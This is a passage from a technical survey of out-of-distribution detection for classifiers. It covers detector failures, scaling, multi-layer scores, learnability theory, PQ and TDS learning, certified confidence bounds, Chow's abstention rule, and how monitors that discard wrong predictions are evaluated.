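The error left by the oracle is irreducible only for linear classifiers that use the last layer's features. In Lee and Kang's tests, a small neural network did slightly better than a linear classifier on the same features (0.991 against 0.989). More importantly, Li and colleagues tested the oracle on the same OOD dataset they had trained it on, a procedure that Lee and Kang found to inflate results. Much of the oracle's advantage probably comes from recognising the dataset. This supports the claim that the useful features differ from one OOD set to the next, but it also means that the oracle's advantage overstates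 how much general-purpose detectors could improve.

### Uncertain about the label or about the source

Low confidence is also an unreliable sign of an OOD input, because a classifier can have good reason to be unsure about an ID image. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a good classifier should divide its probability between them. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these photos and tested how well confidence scores distinguished them from ImageNet-OOD images. The AUROC was only about 0.6.

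Detectors can also miss out-of-distribution images. ImageNet classifiers were as confident about the striped patterns in the Textures dataset as about ImageNet photos, so all the logit-based scores did about as well as chance at telling the two apart.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* supports this with a different comparison. On average, the largest softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ID images with only 0.677. For GRAM, both values were 0.897. So the weakness affects scores based on confidence, but not every score computed from a classifier.

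Li and colleagues also measured FPR95 for 14 models on the same three OOD sets. The average FPR95 was above 60% for each of four scores: the largest softmax probability, the largest logit, entropy and energy. Several of the models are old or small, and none of the four scores comes from the feature-based detectors that lead the table above.

For a language test, Li and colleagues used BART, a model trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of sentence pairs from its training source. They then gave it pairs from SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. FPR95 was 95–96% for SNLI. For QNLI it was 83–88% in the paper's table, although the main text gives a figure above 92%.

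Accepting QNLI inputs is a more serious failure than accepting SNLI inputs. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so its sentence pairs are legal inputs, and a developer might well want the model to accept them. QNLI is a different task, in which the model decides whether a sentence answers a question.

### Do the usual remedies help?

Li and colleagues argue that none of the main ways of improving detectors solves the underlying problem. They first added the Mahalanobis score to the largest softmax probability. This helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD, and ViM was similarly inconsistent. If an OOD image has the same features as an ID image, it also has the same logits, so combining feature-based and logit-based scores doesn't help tell them apart.

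Outlier exposure improved detection on most OOD sets, though not on MNIST digits, which look very different from the photos that Li and colleagues used as outliers. They also trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without outlier exposure, and found that it reduced accuracy by more than 10 points on legal inputs, which were images from other sources and blurred or noisy versions of CIFAR-10. They tested one small network with one outlier set, so the drop in accuracy may be smaller elsewhere, but anyone who uses the method should check for it.

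Adding a "none of these" class worked only for OOD inputs similar to the training outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers. The network rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

Li and colleagues argue against using epistemic uncertainty to detect OOD inputs because it shrinks as the training set grows. More ID data leaves fewer plausible settings of the weights, so networks sampled from the posterior disagree less. With unlimited data they would agree completely, even though OOD inputs would still exist. When Li and colleagues added training data to a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary network.

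That experiment treated only the last layer as uncertain. A last layer has few parameters, and enough ID data can determine all of them. ID data alone can't determine a whole deep network's output for an aeroplane, so in principle the disagreement could persist. Raina and Schmah's MNIST results also count against the argument, since predictive entropy worked better with 5,000 training digits than with 1,000. The argument may still describe what happens with the approximations people use in practice, but it doesn't prove that epistemic uncertainty must fade.

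Li and colleagues give an example in which a wrong density model detects OOD data better than the correct one. The ID and OOD data follow Gaussians with variance 1 and means 0 and 2, respectively. A detector that uses the true ID density rejects values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.855. If the model's mean is instead a huge negative number, the detector rejects the largest values. Its AUROC is then 0.921, the highest possible, although the model describes the ID data very poorly.

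Li and colleagues found the same effect in a real classifier. As they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis score with one that treats all directions alike, the Gaussian model fitted the ID features less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet performed reasonably on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures, whose images it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

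### Larger models

Bigger networks with broader training detect OOD inputs much better, which is the most direct reply to Li and colleagues. A network trained on many kinds of images needs features that tell them apart, so fewer new classes have the same features as old ones. In Li and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet-OOD, the smallest classifier, ResNet-18, had an FPR95 of 83–86%, depending on the score. The largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images, had 45–56%.

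*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, using a Mahalanobis score computed from the network's features without class labels. Average AUROC over nine tests rose from 0.984 for the small version to 0.990 for the medium one and 0.994 for the large one. AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.970 on the hardest test but fell from 0.997 to 0.983 on another.

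Scale helps less when the new classes closely resemble the old ones. Li and colleagues' oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD even with the largest DINOv2 model, and the error fell very slowly as models grew. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best detectors missed 80.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, and still missed 64.4% with a DINOv3 model that has about 260 times as many parameters.

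Large models may also do well simply because they saw the test classes in training. Li and colleagues noticed that models trained on ImageNet-21K did unusually well on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from that same collection. EVA02-L also trained on ImageNet-21K, so the 18.8% in the first table doesn't measure performance on unfamiliar classes. This isn't necessarily a drawback for a developer. If a cat-or-dog app rejects foxes because the underlying network has seen many foxes, it works as intended. But the result doesn't show how the app will handle something that nobody thought to include in the training data.

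Vision-language models provide the clearest evidence on whether detectors fail because of their features or because they lack information about OOD inputs. One method gives the model a list of "negative" names alongside the 1,000 ImageNet class names and rejects an image if it matches the negative names too well. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists on Fi-ImageNet-1k with SigLIP2-g, one of the best models of this type.

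| Negative names | Share of Fi-ImageNet-1k missed |
|---|---|
| None (best score without a list) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a dictionary database | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names that GPT suggested as close relatives of ImageNet classes | 51.3% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% |

With the correct names, the model misses only 6% of the images, so its features are good enough to separate nearly all of them. But a developer can't list those names without knowing what the OOD inputs will be. This suggests that features aren't the main obstacle, at least for the newest models, and that a detector needs information about the OOD inputs.

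### Earlier layers

Li and colleagues' feature experiments use only the last layer before the logits. Earlier layers can contain information that this layer has lost. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that Textures and artificially corrupted photos were easiest to detect in earlier layers, while NINCO was easiest in the last one. Combining several layers improved detection on all the datasets in the study. It helped a nearest-neighbour detector substantially but didn't help a variant of the Mahalanobis score.

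*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared layers in several kinds of network. A single earlier layer rarely did better than the last one. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers improved detection considerably for CLIP but little for vision transformers trained on labelled images, whose earlier layers gave nearly uniform class probabilities.

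Choosing the layers doesn't require OOD data. For each combination of layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues computed the scores of unlabelled ID images, then picked the combination whose scores were most concentrated. For one version of CLIP, this reduced average FPR95 over four OOD sets from 45.6% to 29.0%. For another version, the average fell from 42.3% to 30.7%, but FPR95 on one of the four sets, a collection of scenes, rose from 37.4% to 45.6%. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) also combines layers and reports gains of up to 4.41% in AUROC.

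The "irreducible" error is therefore specific to one layer, and a detector that uses the whole network can sometimes reduce it. The gains are probably largest for unusual textures and image quality. When a new class resembles an old one, the last layer is often the best one to use, but even it may not separate the two classes.

### Which parts of the objection hold up?

Li and colleagues show that a classifier's scores can't be relied on to detect OOD inputs in general, which fits with Zhang and colleagues' proof that every score fails against some OOD source. The scores can still be useful. The best detector in the first table would catch 83% of NINCO images while rejecting 5% of ID images. Without a detector, the system would mislabel every NINCO image. Whether the detector is worth using depends on how common illegal inputs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

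The objection is strongest for a classifier trained from scratch on a few classes that has to reject inputs from similar classes, as in the experiment with cats and dogs. It is weaker for large pretrained models, and Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining to people who use these methods. Their average FPR95 of more than 60% is not a good estimate of what the best current systems achieve on the same kinds of test.

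Li and colleagues' best-supported claim is that detectors lack information about the OOD inputs. Lee and Kang's comparison of same and new OOD sets supports it, as do the lists of negative names. This lack of information also limits Li and colleagues' alternative, which is to estimate directly the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. That probability depends on the other distribution too, so the developer still has to assume something about it.

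Even a perfect estimate of that probability wouldn't show whether an input is legal. Li and colleagues advise developers to decide first whether they want a network to reject shifted inputs or to handle them correctly.

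## Can a detector come with a guarantee?

A detector's measured error rates describe its performance only on the OOD datasets used to test it, while a guarantee would also cover untested inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved that every score fails against some OOD source, so no guarantee can cover all sources. Theorists therefore look for assumptions that make a narrower guarantee possible.

### When is detection learnable?

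Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat detection as a learning problem. A learner receives n labelled ID examples and no OOD data. It outputs a function h that gives every input either one of the class labels or the label "OOD". After deployment, a share α of the inputs come from an OOD source and the rest from the ID source. If R_in(h) is the expected loss on ID inputs and R_out(h) the expected loss on OOD inputs, the overall risk is

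R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h).

The definition also needs a family H of functions that the learner may choose from, and a collection of possible pairs of ID and OOD sources. Detection is learnable if some learner's output h_n satisfies

E[R_α(h_n)] − min R_α(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) falls to 0 as n grows,

for every pair in the collection and every α. The minimum is over all h in H. Learnability therefore doesn't imply a low error rate. If every function in H accepts half of all aeroplanes, a learner that also accepts half of them has succeeded by this definition.

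The ID examples contain no information about α, so the learner outputs the same function whatever α is. Plotted against α, its expected risk is a straight line. It can approach the lowest possible risk for every α only if that also forms a straight line:

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) min R_in(h) + α min R_out(h).

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition and prove that it is necessary for learnability, and also sufficient for a single pair of sources. An earlier version, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), illustrates the condition with the energy score. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the lowest possible risk plotted as a bent line, which the detector's straight line could not match with 15,000, 20,000 or 25,000 training examples.

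For example, suppose a camera fault turns 20% of all photos, pets and aeroplanes alike, into the same grey rectangle, and the detector only has to accept or reject. Accepting everything gives R_in = 0 and rejecting everything gives R_out = 0, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0 for every α. But any detector must either accept the grey rectangles, which adds 0.2α to the overall risk, or reject them, which adds 0.2(1 − α). If 10% of uploads are aeroplanes, accepting is better (0.02 against 0.18), and if 90% are, rejecting is better. The learner can't work out which case it is in from pet photos, however many it has.

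If the collection contains every possible pair of sources, the two sources overlap in some pairs, and detection is unlearnable for any H that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting. Detection is also unlearnable if AUROC replaces the risk. AUROC doesn't depend on α, but two OOD sources can require opposite rankings of the same two inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for most families with a finite VC dimension, including ordinary neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7,398 different images. However, with a single ID class, detection is then learnable only if H contains almost every possible way of accepting some images and rejecting others. A network that large could treat each image separately,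 and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to learn from a realistic number of examples.

A more useful positive result concerns the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. Its risk approaches the best possible as the training set grows, provided that inputs are bounded and OOD inputs are at least some minimum distance from ID inputs. Fang and colleagues leave near-OOD detection open.

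### Letting the learner decide when to stop

The definition above requires one training-set size to be enough for every pair of sources. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker, non-uniform version, in which the learner keeps drawing ID examples until it has enough. The learner must eventually stop, but the number of examples it needs may depend on the source and can't be known in advance.

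Their general recipe starts with a collection of possible pairs, each made up of an ID source and an OOD source, and keeps the pairs whose ID source could have produced the training examples. The detector accepts an input only if none of the OOD sources in the remaining pairs could produce it. It therefore never accepts an OOD input, as long as the true pair is in the collection. The detector is useful only if its false alarms become rare as the training set grows. For instance, if every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input, the detector can safely accept everything within τ of a training example.

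The table gives their results for ID and OOD sources that don't overlap. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

| Further assumption | What the detector accepts | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | No | No |
| OOD inputs are more than τ from ID inputs | Inputs within τ of a training example | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
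| The OOD density changes gradually | Inputs very close to a training example | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID density changes gradually | Inputs where the estimated ID density is high enough | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum size |
| The ID region is convex | The smallest convex region around the training examples | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
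| The ID region is convex and the ID source has a density | The same region | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

The two rows on gradual change list guarantees for near-OOD inputs. An OOD source that never produces a training example has zero density at the training examples. If its density can only change gradually, it must also be low near them.

The result in the first row disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever H contains a perfect detector. In the counterexample, each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose the OOD source always produces the same number, unknown to the learner, and the ID source produces all the others except those extremely close to it. The learner would have to find a tiny gap in the training data, and however many examples it has drawn, the gap could be too small to find. Garov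 and Chaudhuri prove that without further assumptions, every learner has an expected risk of at least α(1 − α) for some pair of sources. When half the inputs are OOD, this bound is 0.25, compared with an expected risk of 0.5 for a coin flip.

They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have properties like the ones in the table. This is plausible for far-OOD data. But the developer has to know either τ or a limit on how fast the density changes. ID data can't confirm a τ that depends on the OOD source. In the feature space where Li and colleagues' cats and dogs overlapped, there was probably no usable τ.

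The number of training examples needed can also be enormous. Five intervals that reach 0.1 to each side can cover a line of length 1, but covering a ten-dimensional cube of side 1 takes at least 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, balls of radius 0.1, and each ball needs its own training example.

### Using the inputs that arrive after deployment

A deployed system receives plenty of inputs without labels, and these contain information about the new distribution Q. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner n labelled examples from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. The learner outputs a classifier h and a selector S, the set of inputs on which the system returns h's answer. Their criterion, PQ learning, requires that with probability at least 1 − δ,

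Pr_P(x ∉ S) + Pr_Q(x ∈ S and h(x) ≠ f(x)) ≤ ε,

where f(x) is the right label. The selector must therefore reject few inputs from the training source and rarely accept an input from Q that h gets wrong. Q can be any distribution. The assumptions concern f instead, which must be the same function under P and Q and must belong to a known family C with a finite VC dimension d.

The criterion doesn't limit how much of Q the selector rejects, because if Q doesn't overlap with P, rejecting all of it may be the only safe choice. But if no input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, the selector rejects at most M times as large a share of Q as of P. In the earlier example with night-time photos, M was 20, so a selector that rejects 0.1% of photos from the training source rejects at most 2% of the uploads.

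Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows for two classes and noiseless labels:

1. Train h on the labelled examples.
2. Among the functions in C that agree with h on every training example, find the one that disagrees with h on the most unlabelled test inputs. Ignore test inputs that the selector already rejects.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, make the selector reject every input on which they disagree, and go back to step 2.
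4. Otherwise, stop.

Ordinary training can do the search in step 2. The learner builds an artificial dataset in which each training example appears n + 1 times with h's label, and each remaining test input appears once with the opposite of h's label. The function that fits this dataset best is the one the algorithm needs. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

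The function h is rarely wrong on accepted test inputs because the true function f is one of the candidates in step 2, since it belongs to C and agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would disagree with h on more than that share, and the algorithm would have continued. False alarms are rare because the selector accepts every training example by construction, and a uniform-convergence argument extends this to new inputs from P.

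With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a share ε* of inputs from P, and accepts and misclassifies at most 2ε* of inputs from Q, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For d = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε* is 29% with 1,000 examples and 1.1% with a million. A neural network's VC dimension is usually so large that the bound is vacuous. The square root is partly unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no learner can do better than a constant times √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Noise adds another limit. If the best function in C has an error rate of η on both distributions, no learner can guarantee that the error and rejection rates are both below √(η/8), which is 5% when η is 2%.

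A small experiment shows why the unlabelled inputs help. Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case handwritten letters and built two test sets. One was half ordinary letters and half capitals. The other was half ordinary letters and half near-copies, thousands of them, of a few letters that the classifier got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain using only training data, rejected 21% of ordinary letters and 46% of the set with capitals, but only 24% of the set with copied errors. Each copy looks like a normal letter, and only the number of copies is suspicious. A basic version of their approach, which trains a second model to distinguish training inputs from test inputs, had low error and few false alarms on both sets at a suitable threshold.

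*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) builds on this work but adds a fixed penalty for each abstention. Its bound on the total loss is an ordinary generalisation bound plus the abstention penalty times the statistical distance between P and Q. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. When night-time photos go from 2% to 40% of the total, the distance is 0.38. If the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the shift adds at most 0.038 to the bound.

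### A threshold on a line

PQ learning doesn't test whether an input is unusual. Suppose the inputs are numbers, the right label is 0 below some unknown threshold and 1 above it, and C contains all functions of this kind. The training set has 1,000 numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the largest number with label 0 is 0.5992 and the smallest with label 1 is 0.6009, the threshold lies between them, and the data determine the label of every number outside that gap.

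The gap's expected length is about 2/1,001, or 0.002. That is twice the average distance between neighbouring examples, because a longer gap is more likely to contain the threshold. A selector that rejects only this gap never accepts a wrong answer and rejects about 0.2% of inputs from the training source. Rejectron rejects parts of the gap only if enough test inputs fall there.

This selector accepts the number 50, although no training example was above 1, because every function in C that fits the data gives 50 the label 1. A nearest-neighbour detector would do the reverse. It would reject 50 as far from the data and accept a number in the gap, which is within about 0.001 of a training example, even though the functions that fit the data disagree on its label. An input's distance from the data therefore does not determine whether its label is settled.

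Which labels the training data determines depends on C. If C also contained functions that switch back to 0 at some higher number, the same data would not determine the label of 50. Whether the data determines the label of the cat with the yellow corner pixel also depends on C. The developer has to choose C, and the proof fails if C does not contain f.

The guarantee also assumes that every input has a correct label, but an aeroplane has none. If all the networks in C that fit the pet photos happen to label the aeroplane a cat, the selector accepts it, just as it accepts 50.

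One way around this is to make legality the label. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that training sets with only one label are useful for anomaly detection. A developer could label every training photo "legal" and choose a family C that contains the true boundary between legal and illegal photos. Rejectron would then guarantee that the system rarely accepts an illegal upload. It might also reject many unfamiliar but legal photos, because the training examples don't determine whether they are legal. But nobody knows how to specify a family that contains this boundary and is small enough to give a useful bound.

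### Rejecting a whole test set

Testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning) has weaker requirements than PQ learning. The learner again receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, but it accepts or rejects Q as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must have an error of at most ε on Q. If P and Q are the same, it must accept. Each requirement may fail with a small probability. A photo app with this kind of check might reject all its uploads because 40% of them are night-time photos. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) also tests whole datasets, and is inspired mainly by Rejectron.

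A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner. It only has to reject the test set when its selector rejects too many of the inputs. In May 2026, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved the surprising converse. A TDS learner that works for every training distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time. The construction has four steps:

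1. Run the TDS learner on samples from P and Q. If it accepts, use its classifier and reject nothing.
2. If it rejects, it can tell a batch of m inputs from Q apart from a batch from P. Start with a batch from P and replace its inputs one by one with inputs from Q. The probability of acceptance falls by some fixed amount in total, so at least one replacement must account for 1/m of the fall. Holding the rest of the batch fixed at that point gives a test for single inputs that is slightly better than guessing.
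3. Use this weak test to divide the inputs into groups, and run the TDS learner again within each group. Continue until, in every group, the learner accepts, or nearly all the inputs come from P, or nearly all come from Q.
4. Reject the groups that consist almost entirely of inputs from Q. In groups where the TDS learner accepted, use its classifier.

The selector rejects few inputs from P because the groups it rejects contain few of them. Groups made up almost entirely of inputs from P contain little of Q, so errors there hardly matter. Standard boosting, the usual way to combine many weak tests, would not work here because it reweights individual inputs, and a classifier that is accurate on the reweighted inputs may be inaccurate on Q.

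Because of this equivalence, the known obstacles to PQ learning also apply to TDS learning. Even for halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, a TDS learner that is efficient for every training distribution would solve a long-standing problem about learning logical formulas that most researchers believe is intractable. Rejectron is consistent with this because it assumes a procedure that always finds the best-fitting function in C, and finding that function is intractable for many simple families. So checking a whole dataset is not fundamentally easier than checking single inputs, at least without assumptions about P.

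Klivans and colleagues also show that label queries avoid the obstacle for halfspaces. Before seeing any test inputs, the learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels to locate the boundary accurately. It accepts inputs that are clearly on one side of the boundary, rescales the rest so that more of them are clearly on one side, and repeats this until few training inputs remain. For photos, a query would mean asking a person to label an image the algorithm made up, and the studies of test generators found that people often can't agree on a label for such images.

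### Faster algorithms for known training distributions

Another way to avoid the hardness results is to assume that the training inputs follow a simple, known distribution. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, take this approach. They first train a classifier with outputs 0 and 1, and then filter the test inputs:

1. Search for a polynomial p of low degree such that the average of the classifier's output times p(x) is much higher on the test inputs than on the training inputs.
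2. Reject every input for which this product is above a suitable threshold, chosen so that the rejected region contains far more of the test inputs than of the training inputs.
3. Repeat this, also with the classifier's output reversed, until no such polynomial remains.

Averages of this kind are called Chow parameters. Earlier filters compared only the inputs. Comparing the inputs together with the classifier's answers lets this filter work under a weaker mathematical condition on C. For logical formulas with s terms on d random bits, the running time falls from roughly d^√s to d^(log² s), ignoring constants in the exponents. These results assume idealised training distributions, such as uniform bits or Gaussians, so the algorithm doesn't yet apply to pet photos.

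The guarantee also covers cases where no function fits both distributions perfectly. Take the function in C with the lowest total error on the two distributions, and let λ_train and λ_test be its errors on each. If the selector may reject a share η of training inputs, the probability that the system accepts a test input and gets it wrong is at most

λ_test + (λ_train + lowest training error in C) / η + ε.

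If both training errors are 1% and η is 5%, the middle term alone is 40%. Illegal inputs raise λ_test, just as they raise λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, so the guarantee could hold even if the selector accepted every aeroplane.

### Stopping before a mistake

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to sequences of actions, so that a system can stop before it makes a mistake. The learner sees an expert's observations and actions in a training environment, but only the expert's observations in the new one. For a self-driving car, the training data could come from vehicles that record steering, and the new data from dashcam videos in another city.

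The algorithm, SeqRejectron, picks one policy and a small set of other policies, called "validators", all of which match every training demonstration. The car follows the first policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement.

A small set of validators is enough because of a symmetry argument. If K validators and one further policy are drawn at random from the same distribution, then on any given route the further policy has at most a 1/(K + 1) chance of being the first to disagree with the car's policy, or 5% for 19 validators. The expert's policy is unknown and might not be a typical draw, but the minimax theorem from game theory extends the argument to every policy that matches the demonstrations, including the expert's.

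Applying Rejectron separately at each of H time steps would require a number of demonstrations that grows with H². The number SeqRejectron requires doesn't depend on H if the total cost of a run is bounded. For policies that always take the same action in the same situation, this number grows like ln|Π|/ε², where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. For policies that choose actions at random, it is at least on the order of 1/ε³.

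The guarantee limits how often the system stops in the training environment and how much worse than the expert it performs in the new environment before stopping. It doesn't cover what happens after the stop. This is reasonable for a robot arm that can pause, but a car on a motorway still needs a safe way to stop.

### Certified ceilings on confidence

A different kind of guarantee applies to single images. Outlier exposure can lower a classifier's confidence on an aeroplane photo, but a tiny change to the pixels may raise it again. A certificate gives an upper bound on the largest softmax probability for every image within a stated distance of the photo.

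One method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), adds simple density models to a classifier, p(x) for ID inputs and o(x) for outliers. It uses them to build in the probabilities that outlier exposure only approaches with ideal training, which are nearly equal for all classes where o(x) is much larger than p(x). With K classes, if p(x)/o(x) is at most b throughout a neighbourhood, no probability there exceeds

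(1 + Kb) / (K(1 + b)).

For ten classes, the ceiling is 11% when b = 0.01 and 55% when b = 1. CCU therefore avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks, whose confidence grows as inputs move far from the training data. But it gives no useful ceiling for inputs close to the training data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Another method, GOOD, certifies a ceiling on the network's confidence that holds for any change to an image of up to a fixed amount per pixel. It passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if two inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2a − b lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every logit, and these ranges give the ceiling. Training lowers the ceiling for a set of outliers. The table shows averages for CIFAR-10 classifiers, with pixel values from 0 to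 1 and changes of up to 0.01.

| Training method | Confidence on CIFAR-10 images | Confidence on CIFAR-100 images | Certified ceiling near CIFAR-100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 79.0% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 85.1% | 31.6% | 100% |
| GOOD, ceiling lowered for the easiest 80% of outliers | 64.1% | 23.1% | 64.4% |
| GOOD, ceiling lowered for all outliers | 49.6% | 34.7% | 46.0% |

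A ceiling of 100% means that the calculation couldn't rule out full confidence, not that any image produces it. Lowering the ceiling also made the classifiers much less confident on legal images. In the last row, the average confidence on CIFAR-10 images is only 3.6 points above the average ceiling for CIFAR-100 images.

Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one known image, so low upper bounds on confidence across a test set don't guarantee low confidence on a new kind of illegal input. A high bound isn't always a fault. A digit classifier trained with GOOD and tested on handwritten letters was most confident on "i" and "l", many of which a person would also read as a 1.

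## When should a prediction be withheld?

For each input, a system that can abstain must either return the classifier's answer or do something else, such as ask a person. Both options have drawbacks. Chow (1957) studied this choice for machines that read printed characters, for example on cheques, and looked for the decisions with the lowest expected loss.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs £10 and asking a person costs £1. If the classifier's answer to an input x has a probability e(x) of being wrong, answering costs £10 · e(x) on average. The system should therefore abstain when e(x) is above 10%. For an error cost c and an abstention cost a, Chow's rule is to abstain when

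e(x) > a/c.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule in a more general form, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. In an invented example, an X-ray classifier has a loss of 100 for a missed pneumonia, 5 for a false diagnosis and 3 for asking a radiologist. The expected loss is lowest if the system answers "healthy" when the probability of pneumonia is below 3%, answers "pneumonia" when it is above 40%, and asks the radiologist when it is in between.

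Deciding whether to withhold a prediction often doesn't require the exact probability that it is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the penalty for abstaining is 0.2 times the penalty for an error, it is enough to know whether the predicted class has a probability above 0.8. The decision is the same at 0.88 as at 0.96.

Deciding whether to withhold a prediction requires knowing whether the chance of error on that particular input is above the 10% threshold. A classifier's average error rate doesn't show this. If the average is 1%, a system that used it for every input would never abstain. An OOD score varies between inputs, but the classifier may still correctly label an unusual input, such as a hairless cat.

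One minus the largest softmax probability gives an estimate of e(x). If the estimate is wrong, the decision can be too. Suppose a classifier gives its answers a probability of 97% on some group of photos but gets only 70% of them right. The system calculates an expected cost of £0.30 per answer when the true figure is £3, so it never refers these photos to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

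### How many errors would a perfect OOD detector catch?

A monitor is the component that discards unsafe predictions. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong predictions it discards. They consider OOD detection a poor proxy for this task.

The experiments paired each of three in-distribution (ID) datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated ID images, and three contained adversarial attacks. With two networks, this made 54 combinations.

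Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true ID and OOD labels. On the sets with new classes, this detector discarded a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The remaining errors were on ID images, which a perfect OOD detector accepts. On altered images and adversarial attacks, it discarded a smaller share of the errors and also many correct predictions. In one example, brightening the images lowered a network's accuracy by about 13 points, but the network still classified more than 80% of them correctly.

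The share of errors that a perfect OOD detector catches depends on how common OOD inputs are. If a test has equal numbers of ID and new-class images, and the network misclassifies 7.5% of the ID images and all of the new-class ones, the detector catches 1/1.075 of the errors, or 93%. In a photo app with 100,000 uploads, of which 1% are illegal, a classifier that gets 1% of the legal photos wrong makes 1,000 errors on illegal photos and 990 on legal ones, so a perfect detector catches only about half. Benchmarks with many OOD images therefore make OOD detection look more useful for catching errors than it would be in such an app.

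Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box, which rejects inputs whose features lie outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. The researchers gave each of the other five monitors the best possible threshold for each test, which a developer would not know in advance.

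One practical suggestion is to fit a monitor only to the training images that the network classifies correctly. A monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. One network in the study misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving such images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were real errors stayed at about 68%.

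### Risk and coverage

Research on selective prediction evaluates the classifier and the monitor together. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers risk. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) recommends averaging the risk over all thresholds, which gives the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC).

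Suppose a system ranks four photos from most to least confident, and only its third answer is wrong. The risk is 0 for the first photo, 0 for the first two, 33% for the first three and 25% for all four, so the AURC, which is the average of these, is 15%. If the wrong answer had come last, the AURC would have been 6%. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC. This is by design, because preventing an error is at least as good as catching it.

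Jaeger and colleagues tested scores from several research fields on six image datasets. This table shows AURC for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis score |
|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unfamiliar subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
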